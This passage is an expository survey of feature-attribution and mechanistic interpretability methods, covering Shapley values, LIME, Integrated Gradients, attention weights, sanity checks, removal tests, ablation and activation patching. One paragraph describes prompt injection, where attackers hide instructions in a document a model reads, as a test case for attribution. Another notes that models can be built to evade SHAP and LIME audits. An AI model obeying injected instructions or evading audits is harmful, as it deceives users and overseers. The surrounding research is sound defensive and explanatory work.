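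The conditional version avoids unrealistic inputs, such as a house with one room and five bathrooms, but it can give credit to a feature the model never uses if that feature is correlated with one the model does use. Sundararajan and Najmi describe a model that returns y² and ignores x. Almost all the data have x = 1 and y equal to 1 or 2, and one very rare row has x = 5 and y = 5. For that row, knowing x reveals y, so the two features share the difference between the output of 25 and the average of about 2.5, and each gets about 11.25. In a linear model that predicted the progression of diabetes from ten features, the seven features that had no influence on the output all received nonzero conditional scores.

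Such scores would give a false alarm to someone checking whether a lending model uses a protected characteristic, but they may be useful to someone who wants to know what a characteristic reveals about the model's likely output. Sparse data also causes a problem, because if every value in a row is unique in the dataset, knowing any one feature identifies the row, and all the features get equal scores whatever the model computes.

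Computing exact Shapley values for n features requires a model output for each of the 2ⁿ subsets of those features. Sundararajan and colleagues note that for a 100 by 100 pixel image, adding the pixels in even a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network. Practical versions sample the subsets, group pixels into patches, or exploit the structure of a particular kind of model.

### Fitting a simple model around the input

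Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, which needs no access to the model's gradients. It replaces the model with a weighted sum that imitates it near one input:

1. Divide the input into parts, such as words or patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies with random parts removed. In images, grey replaces the removed patches.
3. Run the model on every copy.
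4. Fit a weighted sum to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original.

Step 4 finds the weights w that minimize

Σ_z π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]², with g(z) = w_0 + Σ_i w_i z_i and π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²)

Here z_i is 1 if part i is present and 0 if it is missing, D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly a copy's weight falls as D grows. LIME also limits how many parts may have a nonzero weight, so that people can read the result. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction of a random forest took under three seconds on a laptop in 2016, while explaining one image classification by the Inception network took about ten minutes.

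Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to examine a classifier that separated messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, almost all of them in the atheism group. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that how an input is divided into parts limits what LIME can find. For example, removing patches cannot explain a model that labels an image "retro" because the whole image is sepia.

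The two-switch unit has four copies, with outputs 1, 1, 1 and 0. If they all count equally, the best weighted sum is ¼ + ½x1 + ½x2, so each switch scores ½. This sum is off by ¼ at every point and predicts 1.25 at (1, 1). If copies near (1, 1) count more, the scores shrink, because the only copy with a different output, the one with both switches off, is the farthest away. If a copy with one switch off has weight r, each score is r/(1 + r).

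| Width σ | Weight with one switch off | Weight with both off | Score for each switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.0003 | 0.02 |

Lundberg and Lee show that, with certain weights, this regression computes Shapley values. They call the method Kernel SHAP. The weights force the sum to equal the model's output when all the parts are present and when all are missing. In the example with two switches, each switch again gets ½.

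*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) extends the connection to eight methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. All eight fit a linear function to the model, but over different neighbourhoods of the input and with different measures of error. Han and colleagues prove that an explanation that fits one neighbourhood well fails on some other neighbourhood unless the model is linear. In the two-switch unit, a constant output of 1 exactly matches the three settings with a switch on and is completely wrong for the fourth. Every linear function is off by at least ¼ on at least one of the four settings.

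### The baseline sets the question

The scores for the two-switch unit at (1, 1) look contradictory only if they answer the same question.

| Method | Question | Score for each switch |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Would a slight change in this switch change the output? | 0 |
| Occlusion | Would the output change if only this switch were off? | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients or Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | What share does this switch have in the rise from 0 to 1? | ½ |
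| Integrated Gradients or Shapley values, baseline (1, 0) | What share does it have in the change since only the first switch was on? | 0 |
| Linear surrogate, equal weights | How much does this switch add on average over all four settings? | ½ |
| Linear surrogate, very narrow weights | How much does it add close to (1, 1)? | Near 0 |

Every answer is correct, but none of them alone shows that either switch would have been enough, the most useful fact about this decision. A person could work that out by combining the zeros from occlusion with the halves from (0, 0), but only because the unit is so small.

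The average output over a dataset can also serve as the baseline. In the invented data of the second section, 80% of inputs have at least one switch on, so the average output is 0.8. If we fill in missing switches with values drawn from those data, each switch gets a Shapley value of 0.1. Together, these values explain the 0.2 by which the output exceeds the average, rather than the full difference between 0 and 1.

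A baseline of zeros may not be neutral, because, as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out, the meaning of zero is often arbitrary. Suppose a linear model adds 10 points for men. If the data record men as 1 and women as 0, a zero baseline gives gender a score of 10 for a man and 0 for a woman. If the data record women as 1 and men as 0, the scores for the same model are 0 for a man and −10 for a woman. With the average as the baseline, and equally many men and women, a man gets 5 and a woman −5 under either coding.

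Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a baseline by asking, "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" A bank could compare a refused applicant with the average applicant, or with one it barely approved. The two comparisons might give different main reasons for the refusal, and only the second concerns what separated this applicant from approval. Readers therefore need to know the baseline to interpret published attribution scores.

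### Scores for the words in a prompt

A language model produces a score for every possible next token, so a user has to choose which output token to explain before applying the methods above to its score. Gradient methods compute a gradient for every number in each input token's embedding and add up the results to get one score per token. Sundararajan and colleagues used Integrated Gradients this way on a translation system and attributed most of the score for the German "morgen" to the English "morning". They used 100 to 1,000 steps because the network was so nonlinear. Removal methods need a separate run for each token, or for each sentence if the user groups the tokens, so long prompts require many runs.

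It is hard to choose what to put in place of a missing word. Sundararajan and colleagues use an embedding of zeros. They admit that it corresponds to no real text, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is a natural limit as importance decreases. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) object that zero vectors and random tokens are unlike anything in a model's training, so the change in output may reflect how the model handles strange input rather than what the missing word contributed.

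Their solution is to change the training. Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs, learns by reconstructing text in which a special mask token hides some of the words. The mask therefore already means "no information here" to the model, and the score of an input token is how much the output token's score falls when the mask replaces it:

score of token i = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x with token i masked)

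This deals with the unfamiliar input, but the evidence comes from a company describing its own model, and the method doesn't help explain models trained without masks. It also has the same weakness as occlusion. If a prompt mentions a patient's penicillin allergy twice, masking either mention alone may change nothing, so both would score near 0. Masking them together would reveal their effect, but the user would have to know which tokens belong together.

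### Attention weights as an explanation

Most language models already compute something that looks like a feature attribution. In each attention head, every token position i gives a weight to each position j it can draw on, and the head's output is a weighted sum:

α_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

output_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j

The model computes three lists, q (query), k (key) and v (value), from the numbers it holds for each position. The query and key lists have length d. The attention weights are positive and add up to 1, and people often display them as a heatmap over the words.

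The argument for reading attention weights as an explanation is that they take part in the network's computation, whereas LIME's weights belong to a separate model. Attention weights also require no extra computation, and in translation they often link a translated word to its counterpart in the original sentence.

Sundararajan and colleagues object that attention is only one way an input token can influence the output. In the recurrent networks they discuss, information also flows through the memory cell and the recurrent state. In transformers, the networks behind today's language models, information can similarly bypass attention through the residual stream, to which each layer adds its result. After a few layers, the numbers at one position also contain information from many tokens, so a large attention weight on the position of "not" doesn't necessarily mean that the word itself mattered.

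A weight also doesn't measure the size of the value it multiplies. A position with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1 contributes 0.09 to the sum, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5 contributes 0.5, although a heatmap of the weights would barely show it. If two positions hold the same value, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 produce the same sum as 0.1 and 0.9, so the apparent preference for one position doesn't affect the output.

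In 2019, Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* reported that attention weights in recurrent text classifiers often correlated poorly with gradient-based scores, and that very different weights could leave a prediction almost unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They argued that altering the weights for one prediction at a time does not produce a model that anyone could have trained, and that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what one requires of an explanation. When they trained whole models to reach similar predictions with different attention, the resulting weights guided a simple classifier less well than the original weights did.

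Jain and Wallace's objection about gradients is the weaker of their two, because gradient scores measure something different from attention weights and can't serve as the standard for judging them. The objection about interchangeable weights is stronger, but it refutes only the claim that the weights are the only possible explanation of an output. The weights still accurately record how a head mixed the values at different positions. Testing whether the output depended on that mixture requires an experiment that changes the weights in a running model.

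## Tests of feature attributions

A person may be unable to tell by looking whether a heatmap depends on the network. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, traces the outline of a bird without using a classifier, so a heatmap that shows the same outline can look like a good explanation of the label "bird" even if it doesn't depend on the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared edge detection with popular attribution methods, and some of the heatmaps looked strikingly similar to the edges. Researchers therefore also use tests that do not rely on a heatmap's appearance.

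### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo and colleagues computed a heatmap for a trained network, replaced the network's weights with random numbers, and computed the heatmap for the same image again. If a method explains what the network has learned, the two heatmaps should differ. The researchers randomized Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 steps from the output down to the input, and repeated the test on small networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks got more than 95% of the training examples right, which was possible only by memorizing them. The heatmaps for these networks should also differ from those for a normally trained network.

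The plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight the activation maps of the last convolutional layer and highlights broad regions. Guided Backpropagation, which computes the gradient but discards negative values during the backward pass, showed no change no matter how many layers were random. It still marked most of a digit as positive evidence when the network had memorized shuffled labels.

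With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of the bird remained visible. Both methods multiply by the input, so the input can dominate the picture. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 8 and 8. With gradients of 1, −2, 3 and −1, gradient times input gives 0, 0, 24 and −8. With random gradients of −2, 1, −1 and 2, it gives 0, 0, −8 and 16. Both nonzero scores have changed sign, but a heatmap without signs still highlights the same two pixels.

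Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to using this test to rank methods. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse on it than the gradient methods, but clearly beat them when the researchers covered parts of the image and checked whether the output changed as the heatmap predicted. Binder and colleagues trace the conflict partly to the way researchers compare maps. A common measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), multiplies a term for average brightness by this one:

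(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a small patch, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. Pure noise has near-zero covariance with any other map, so its similarity is usually very low, which counts as a pass. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which helps them pass.

Binder and colleagues point out that randomizing the weights of only the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no later layer can respond to it, whatever its weights. A faithful explanation should then give the lake a low score before and after randomization. In ResNet-34, an image classifier with connections that skip layers, randomizing a single layer left the 1,000 class scores strongly correlated with the original ones. An explanation should not change much if the function it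 explains hardly changes.

Other choices in a test's design also affect whether a method passes. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that results depend on how researchers randomize the weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used tasks in which each image contains several objects but only one determines the label. On these tasks, both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object and gave maps visibly different from those of a random network.

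The result of a randomization test can also depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) presents an image classifier that produces its own heatmaps. After randomization, the overlap between the 10% of patches with the highest scores in the new and original heatmaps was only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Yet the heatmaps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which on its own would suggest that they had failed the test. Smooth maps without negative values can have a high cosine similarity even when they highlight different places. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), randomizing the last three layers of a network left the rank correlation for a version of LRP at about 1.00 but reduced its SSIM to between 0.45 and 0.56.

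An attribution method that returns the same map for any weights cannot help someone find a fault in those weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls checks for this failure necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be uninformative. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a wider range of controls, including networks with only one block randomized and networks whose training stopped early, which can show more precisely what an explanation depends on.

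### Removing what the heatmap marks

A removal test deletes the features with the highest scores and records how far the output falls. Researchers can delete them one by one and plot the output, or start from a blurred image and add them back. For text, they often use two numbers, where S is the set of top-scored words:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without S)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(S alone)

A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing its words lowers the output, and sufficiency near zero, because those words alone preserve the output.

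When both switches are on in the two-switch unit, an explanation that names only x1 has a perfect sufficiency score of 0 and a comprehensiveness score of 0, the worst possible value here. The explanation correctly identifies a cause, but removing x1 doesn't change the output because x2 alone is enough to produce it. A poor removal score can therefore reflect overdetermination instead of a bad attribution.

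Deleting features also creates inputs unlike anything in the training data. A black square on a photograph adds four sharp edges, and the class score may fall because of them. Binder and colleagues reduced this problem by replacing patches with blurred copies of themselves, but they still describe the altered images as outlier-like. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues tried to separate this effect from the loss of information by deleting the top-scored pixels from the training and test images and training a new network on what remained. If the pixels were important, the new network should be much less accurate. For several common methods, including Integrated Gradients, deleting the top-scored pixels reduced accuracy no more than deleting random ones. The retrained networks also stayed fairly accurate with most of the pixels missing, which suggests that much of the fall in an ordinary removal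 test can come from the unusual inputs. However, a retrained network can learn to use other pixels, so this test measures how much information the deleted pixels carried, not how much the original network relied on them.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines scores as faithful if they predict the effects of a specified set of interventions within a chosen margin and the model met those kinds of altered input in training. Gradient methods fail this test because the effect of a tiny change does not predict the effect of deleting a word. Ordinary removal methods fail because they use kinds of altered input that the model did not meet in training. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, cite work showing that developers can also exploit unnatural inputs to hide discrimination from SHAP and LIME. A model can be built to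 recognize the artificial copies of an input that these methods create and behave fairly only on those.

Language models are also difficult to test by removing input, because they can write plausible text from what they memorized in training. For this reason, in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026), removing the sentences that an attribution method had selected had only a limited effect on generated biographies. As with the two switches, the prompt and the model's memory can each be enough to produce the text.

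A test's scoring can also favour one method over another. Some tests remove each token with a probability that depends on its attribution score. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that methods with different average scores then keep different amounts of text. If one method's scores average 0.8 and another's 0.2, the first may keep four times as many tokens, regardless of how well it ranks them. The paper rescales the scores so that every method keeps the same expected amount.

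Even with these problems, removal tests can reveal consistent differences between methods. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) evaluated CAGE, a method that also traces a prompt's influence through the tokens the model generates before its answer. Across two models, two datasets and two removal measures, CAGE beat direct attribution in all 40 comparisons, by an average of 11% overall and 16% on mathematics problems. These scores support the claim that intermediate tokens matter, but both measures alter the input, so they have the weakness described above.

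A change in a removal score is also weak evidence of a change in other properties of a model, such as fairness. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, trained LegalBERT, a language model for legal text, to predict alleged human rights violations, with and without a penalty intended to reduce stereotyping. In all five training runs, the sufficiency of SHAP explanations was worse with the penalty, while accuracy and fairness did not change. The penalty had the same effect when its word pairs were shuffled, so the damage did not come from anything specific to stereotypes.

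### Planting a known cause

Researchers rarely know the correct explanation of a network's decision, but they can train a network to rely on something they added themselves. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using hand and knee X-rays and photographs of dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of a single class as a shortcut for the network to learn.

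They then checked that the network had learned the shortcut by adding it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counting how often the label switched to the affected class. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if the label switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every shortcut and class.

Three comparisons measured whether the heatmaps would help someone find the problem.

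- For a network with a shortcut and an image that contains it, the heatmap should highlight only the shortcut.
- For an image without the shortcut, the heatmaps from normal and affected networks should differ. If they look the same, users have no reason to be suspicious.
- For an image that contains the shortcut, a normal network's heatmap should not resemble an affected network's. If it does, users may reject a sound network.

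When the researchers knew which shortcut to look for, the four attribution methods they tested could detect the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur. The methods also produced false alarms on normal networks. When the shortcut was unknown, none of them could reliably reveal it.

The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier. Some saw only its predictions, while others also saw a heatmap, the most influential training examples or scores for concepts such as the striped pattern. None of the explanations helped people who had not been told about possible shortcuts. Among those who had been told, only the concept scores helped, and only for visible shortcuts.

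This is consistent with the discovery of the source tag in the horse photographs. The tag was common there, so researchers who examined many heatmaps were bound to see it highlighted. Adebayo and colleagues advise users who suspect a shortcut to compute attributions on inputs that contain it, for the class associated with it.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that heatmaps may contain evidence that people miss. They trained 100 networks with a shortcut and 100 without, on images of simple shapes. They then trained a separate classifier on heatmaps from 70 networks in each group to predict which group a network came from. On heatmaps from the remaining networks, it was right 80% of the time when the shortcut was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise added to the whole image, against 50% for guessing. It often succeeded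 even on images without the shortcut. But the classifier needed 140 networks with known answers to learn from, which a hospital that buys one network would not have. Both studies can be right, because the earlier one tested what people notice and this one tested what a trained classifier can detect.

Cardozo and colleagues also found that heatmaps of pure random noise scored between 0.965 and 0.996 on all three 2022 measures, hardly different from ideal heatmaps. The SSIM formula allows both this result and the finding of Binder and colleagues that noise has a low SSIM. With zero covariance and C = 0.0009, a common value for maps scaled from 0 to 1, the term shown earlier is about 0.04 if each map has a variance of 0.01 and about 0.98 if each has a variance of 0.00001. SSIM values are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the maps, although this may not be the whole reason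 for the high scores.

Tests with planted causes also assume that the planted cause is the only correct answer. The 85% threshold shows that adding the tag is usually enough to change the label, but not that the network ignores the bones when an X-ray has both the tag and the bones typical of the class. A heatmap that highlights both might be accurate and still lose points. Planted shortcuts are also simpler than many real ones, so a method that does well on them may do worse on real ones.

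For language models, the planted cause can be text. *PromptLocate* (2025) studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model reads. Attribution methods should give these instructions high scores if they caused the output, but the methods located them with suboptimal accuracy. The scores became less informative when the hidden text stopped the model from doing its original task without making it follow the attacker's instructions. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) reviews similar tests on text classifiers. In those tests, the best method depended on the type of shortcut, and small changes in a method's settings had large effects.

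### Comparing rankings

The easiest test is to run several attribution methods on the same prediction and compare their rankings, for example by counting how many of the top k features two methods share. This requires no change to the network or the data. If the input has ten features and k is 3, two random rankings share 30% of their top features on average, so the overlap has to be well above 30% to show agreement.

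Krishna, Han and colleagues compared six explanation methods on six types of model and four datasets in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and the methods often disagreed. Data scientists in the study often resolved the conflicts with improvised rules of thumb. Methods also disagreed about a retinal scan in *qZACH-ViT*. Gradient and occlusion methods highlighted a narrow area at the bottom, while two other methods spread their scores more widely for the same prediction.

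Disagreement between methods does not by itself show that one is wrong, because they may measure different things, as they did for the two-switch unit. Agreement is not independent confirmation either. For a linear model with the same baseline, SHAP and Integrated Gradients both reduce to w_i(x_i − x′_i), the weight times the difference from the baseline, so they would agree even if that quantity were unhelpful for the user's purpose.

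### What a score cannot tell about a change

People often read an attribution as advice or as a prediction. If income has a positive score in a loan decision, an applicant may conclude that a higher income would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, cite a study of clinical trials whose researchers concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of how a treatment affects survival. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such inferences can fail whenever the following conditions hold:

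- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score is the one its own function would get alone.
- **A moderately rich class of models.** The model could have any of the local behaviours in question near the input and continue in straight pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks with max(0, z) units satisfy this easily.
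- **A distant baseline.** The feature can vary continuously around the input, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes that interest the user.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients are complete and linear. Linearity lets the proof treat one feature separately, and completeness then fixes that feature's score as the difference between the function's outputs at the input and at the baseline. The score therefore does not depend on how the function behaves between those two points.

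Two models that behave differently can get the same attribution under completeness. For example, f and g each have one feature, x, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. The output of f rises steadily from 0 to 1, while the output of g rises from 0 to 1.5 at x = ½ and then falls to 1. Completeness requires the score for x to equal the change in output between the baseline and the input, which is 1 for both models.

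| Function | Score of x at x = 1 | Slope at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| f: x | 1 | 1 |
| g: 3x up to ½, then 2 − x | 1 | −1 |
| h: 3x − 1 up to ½, then x | 2 | 1 |
| k: 1 − 2x up to ½, then 2x − 1 | 0 | 2 |

If x rises to 1.1, f rises to 1.1 but g drops to 0.9. An applicant who wants a higher output should therefore raise x under f and lower it under g, but the score does not distinguish the two cases. Near the input, h behaves exactly like f, but its score is twice as large because its output at the baseline is −1. The score for k is 0, although k responds more strongly to a small change than any of the others.

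Suppose someone who sees a score of 1 says "rising" with probability q. They are right about f with probability q and about g with probability 1 − q. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would for someone who ignored the score and tossed a coin, biased or not. The theorem extends this argument to any pair of local behaviours that a user wants to distinguish, so no rule based only on the scores can guarantee better results than random guessing.

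Han and colleagues had shown that a linear explanation of a nonlinear model fails in some neighbourhood. Bilodeau and colleagues show that it can fail in the neighbourhood the user asks about. The scores correctly measure the rise of 1 in g between the baseline and the input, but it is a mistake to use that rise to predict how g will change beyond the input.

Like the theorem about prototypes, this is a worst-case result, and training might rarely produce functions like g. Bilodeau and colleagues address this objection with a simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Under certain conditions on the baseline, the score and the slope at x = 1 have opposite signs for between a quarter and half of these models. For example, if n is 2 and the baseline values are 0.8 and −0.8 with equal probability, the signs differ whenever a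 lies between 0.5 and about 2.8, which is true of about 31% of the models.

They also tested ten networks trained on each of five tabular and three image datasets, varying one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to find out whether raising it increased the output and whether it had much effect at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing on almost all of these questions. On some tabular data, plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) did much better. On images, every method was near chance. The image results are weaker evidence against the methods because the test covered single pixels, and people usually want to know about larger regions. The tabular results are stronger evidence, since a user would ask about a single column such as income.

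### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and running the model on inputs that answer it. To find out whether raising x from 1 would help, someone can compute the output at x = 1.1, which is 1.1 for f and 0.9 for g. For a tiny change, the gradient is enough. For a larger range, they can sample points and check whether the output changes by more than a chosen amount.

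This works if the function's slope stays below a known limit L, so that a change in output cannot hide in an arbitrarily narrow spike. For a single feature that can vary by δ, and a change in output of size ε, the chance of detecting the dependence with n random queries is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each query has a 40% chance of success, and five queries detect the dependence about 92% of the time. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that testing ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, takes roughly 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90% with no false alarms. That may be practical for a small classifier, but it takes a lot of computation for a large language model, and it answers only one question about one input. The test also requires a known limit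 on the slope, which users of large networks may not have.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied a similar test to the inside of a language model. It scored 116 latents of a sparse autoencoder and then changed each latent's activation while the model ran. The scores came from a linear model in one part of the study and a small neural network in the other. For the linear model, SHAP and Integrated Gradients gave the same results. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the size of the latents' effects and −0.05 with the direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. The linear model's weights did better on direction, at 0.41.

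One possible reason is that attributions multiply a weight by a difference from the baseline. If a latent has a weight of 2, an activation of 0 and a baseline of 1, its score is 2 × (0 − 1) = −2, even though amplifying the latent would raise the output. The results were similar in the small neural network, where the scores correlated weakly with the size of a latent's effect (about 0.28) and not significantly with its direction. The effects of changing a latent only at the last token matched the scores better than the effects of changing it at every token.

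### From the model to the world

Scientists increasingly train networks on data about the brain, the climate or disease and use attributions to study these subjects. An explanation can pass every test of its faithfulness to the network without answering the scientific question. *GeoXplain* (2026) produces heatmaps for Aurora, a weather forecasting model. The heatmaps collapsed, as they should, when the researchers randomized the whole network, but the paper cautions that this does not establish scientific validity.

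Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even perfectly accurate predictions and a perfectly faithful explanation would not show whether the model reaches its predictions the way the phenomenon produces its outcomes. A claim about mechanism requires showing this.

Adebayo and colleagues mention a network, trained to detect hip fractures, that relied on the type of scanner. A faithful attribution would highlight evidence of the scanner type. Doctors know that scanners don't cause fractures, so they would not misread this as a cause. In a field where the mechanism is unknown, researchers could mistake the same kind of attribution for a discovery.

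Some philosophers hold that reliable prediction can justify belief even if the model and the world share no structure. Oh and Jin accept this for predictions, but not for claims about causes. They see faithful explanations as a source of hypotheses, but even then require outside support, such as existing theory, evidence from systems with a known structure, or an experiment on the phenomenon. They leave open how much support is enough. By their argument, attributions can still be useful to science, but a better attribution method cannot replace the experiment.

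## Changing a network's internal parts to find the cause

The attribution scores in the last two sections describe how a network's output depends on its input, but two networks can share that dependence and still compute the output differently. For example, the two wirings of the two-switch unit, 1 − h and u − v, give the same output for every setting of the switches, so flipping switches can't show which wiring a network uses.

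Changing an internal value will distinguish the two networks. In one network, u is 2 and v is 1 when both switches are on, so forcing v to 0 raises the output from 1 to 2. In the other network, the output cannot exceed 1 because h is never negative.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability run experiments like this on trained networks to learn which algorithm a network follows and which of its parts carry out each step.

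### Switching a part off

Ablation means disabling a part of the network and observing what happens to the output. The part can be a single unit, an attention head or a whole layer.

1. Choose a behaviour, some prompts that produce it, and a number M that measures it. For a language model, M is often the score of the correct next token minus the score of a particular wrong one.
2. Run the model and record M.
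3. Run it again, but replace the part's activation with zero or with its average over many inputs. The rest of the network computes as usual.
4. Compare the two values of M.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, express the result as a necessity score:

necessity = 1 − M(part ablated) / M(intact model)

If ablating a part lowers M from 4 to 1, the necessity is 0.75. They recommend also ablating random parts of the same size for comparison, since removing almost anything may do some damage. A specificity score divides the effect on the chosen behaviour by the summed effects on that behaviour and several others. If an ablation lowers M by 3 for the chosen behaviour and by 1 for each of three others, the specificity is 3/6, or 0.5. The part matters for the chosen behaviour, but half of the damage is to the other three.

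The replacement value raises the same problem as the baseline in an attribution method. Later layers may never have received a zero from this part during training, so a drop in M may partly reflect their response to an unfamiliar input.

### Copying an activation from another run

Activation patching replaces one part's activation with its value from a run on a different input, which avoids using an arbitrary value. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher records the activations from the Eiffel Tower run, then runs the Colosseum prompt and overwrites one part's activation with the recorded one. If "Paris" becomes more likely, that part carries information about which building the prompt mentions.

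The usual measure is the share of the difference between the two runs that the copied activation restores:

recovery = (M_patched − M_Colosseum) / (M_Eiffel − M_Colosseum)

If M is the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome", and its values are 5 for the Eiffel Tower, −3 for the Colosseum and 1 for the patched run, the recovery is 4/8, or 0.5. Barez and colleagues point out that this number can exceed 1 or fall below 0, and becomes unstable when the two original runs hardly differ in M.

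Researchers can also patch in the other direction, copying a Colosseum activation into the Eiffel Tower run to see whether the network still outputs "Paris". A variant called path patching replaces the activation only along the path from one part of the network to another. It can show, for example, that a head matters because of what it passes to one later head.

### Finding a circuit

A circuit is a subnetwork that connects inputs to outputs and reproduces a chosen behaviour. ACDC, an automatic method that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, starts at the output and works backwards. It patches each connection in turn and deletes it if M changes by less than a chosen threshold. If the change is larger, it keeps the connection and then tests the ones that feed into it. The remaining connections form the circuit. The result depends on the threshold and on the order of the tests, and each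 connection needs a separate run of the model.

Edge attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate:

effect of a connection ≈ ∂M/∂h · (h_clean − h_corrupted)

Here h is the activation that travels along the connection, first for the original input and then for the altered one. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for all connections at once, which replaces 30,000 runs for a model with 30,000 connections. The formula multiplies the gradient by a difference from a baseline, applied inside the network, and it can be wrong wherever the output does not change linearly. Other methods use gradient descent to learn which connections can be removed. They usually find smaller circuits, but the result varies with the optimization settings.

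Researchers judge a circuit by how well it does alone. They replace the activations of everything outside it and compute

sufficiency = M(only the circuit intact) / M(intact model)

A value near 1 is good, whereas the best sufficiency score for text explanations in the last section is 0. In small networks, researchers can also measure the circuit error, which is the number of inputs on which the circuit and the full network give different answers. Many call a circuit faithful only if it is both necessary and sufficient.

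One well-supported circuit completes repeated sequences, such as predicting C after A B C A B. In a small transformer with two layers of attention, a head in the first layer writes information about each token into the position after it, so the position of C holds a record that B came before. At the second B, a head in the next layer, called the induction head, attends to the position with that record and raises the score of C as the next token. Barez and colleagues report that ablating induction heads impairs the small model's ability to use earlier text, and that the heads appear abruptly in training at the same time as this ability improves sharply. In larger models the mechanism is more complicated.

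### Two pathways that are each enough

These measures work well when one part does one job. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a minimal network where they don't work well. The input X is 0 or 1, two internal units A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. This is the two-switch unit with both switches wired to X.

When X = 1, A and B overdetermine the output. Ablating either one alone changes nothing, so each has a necessity of 0, but ablating both turns the output off. The effect of patching depends on its direction. Copying A's activation from a run with X = 1 into a run with X = 0 changes the output fully to 1, while copying it the other way has no effect.

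Searching for circuits has the same problem. The table shows what each candidate circuit returns when the units outside it are set to 0. In the last two columns, X is 0 and one unit is forced to 1. This has no effect on a candidate's output if the forced unit lies outside that candidate.

| Circuit | X = 1 | X = 0 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither unit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
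| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Full network | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

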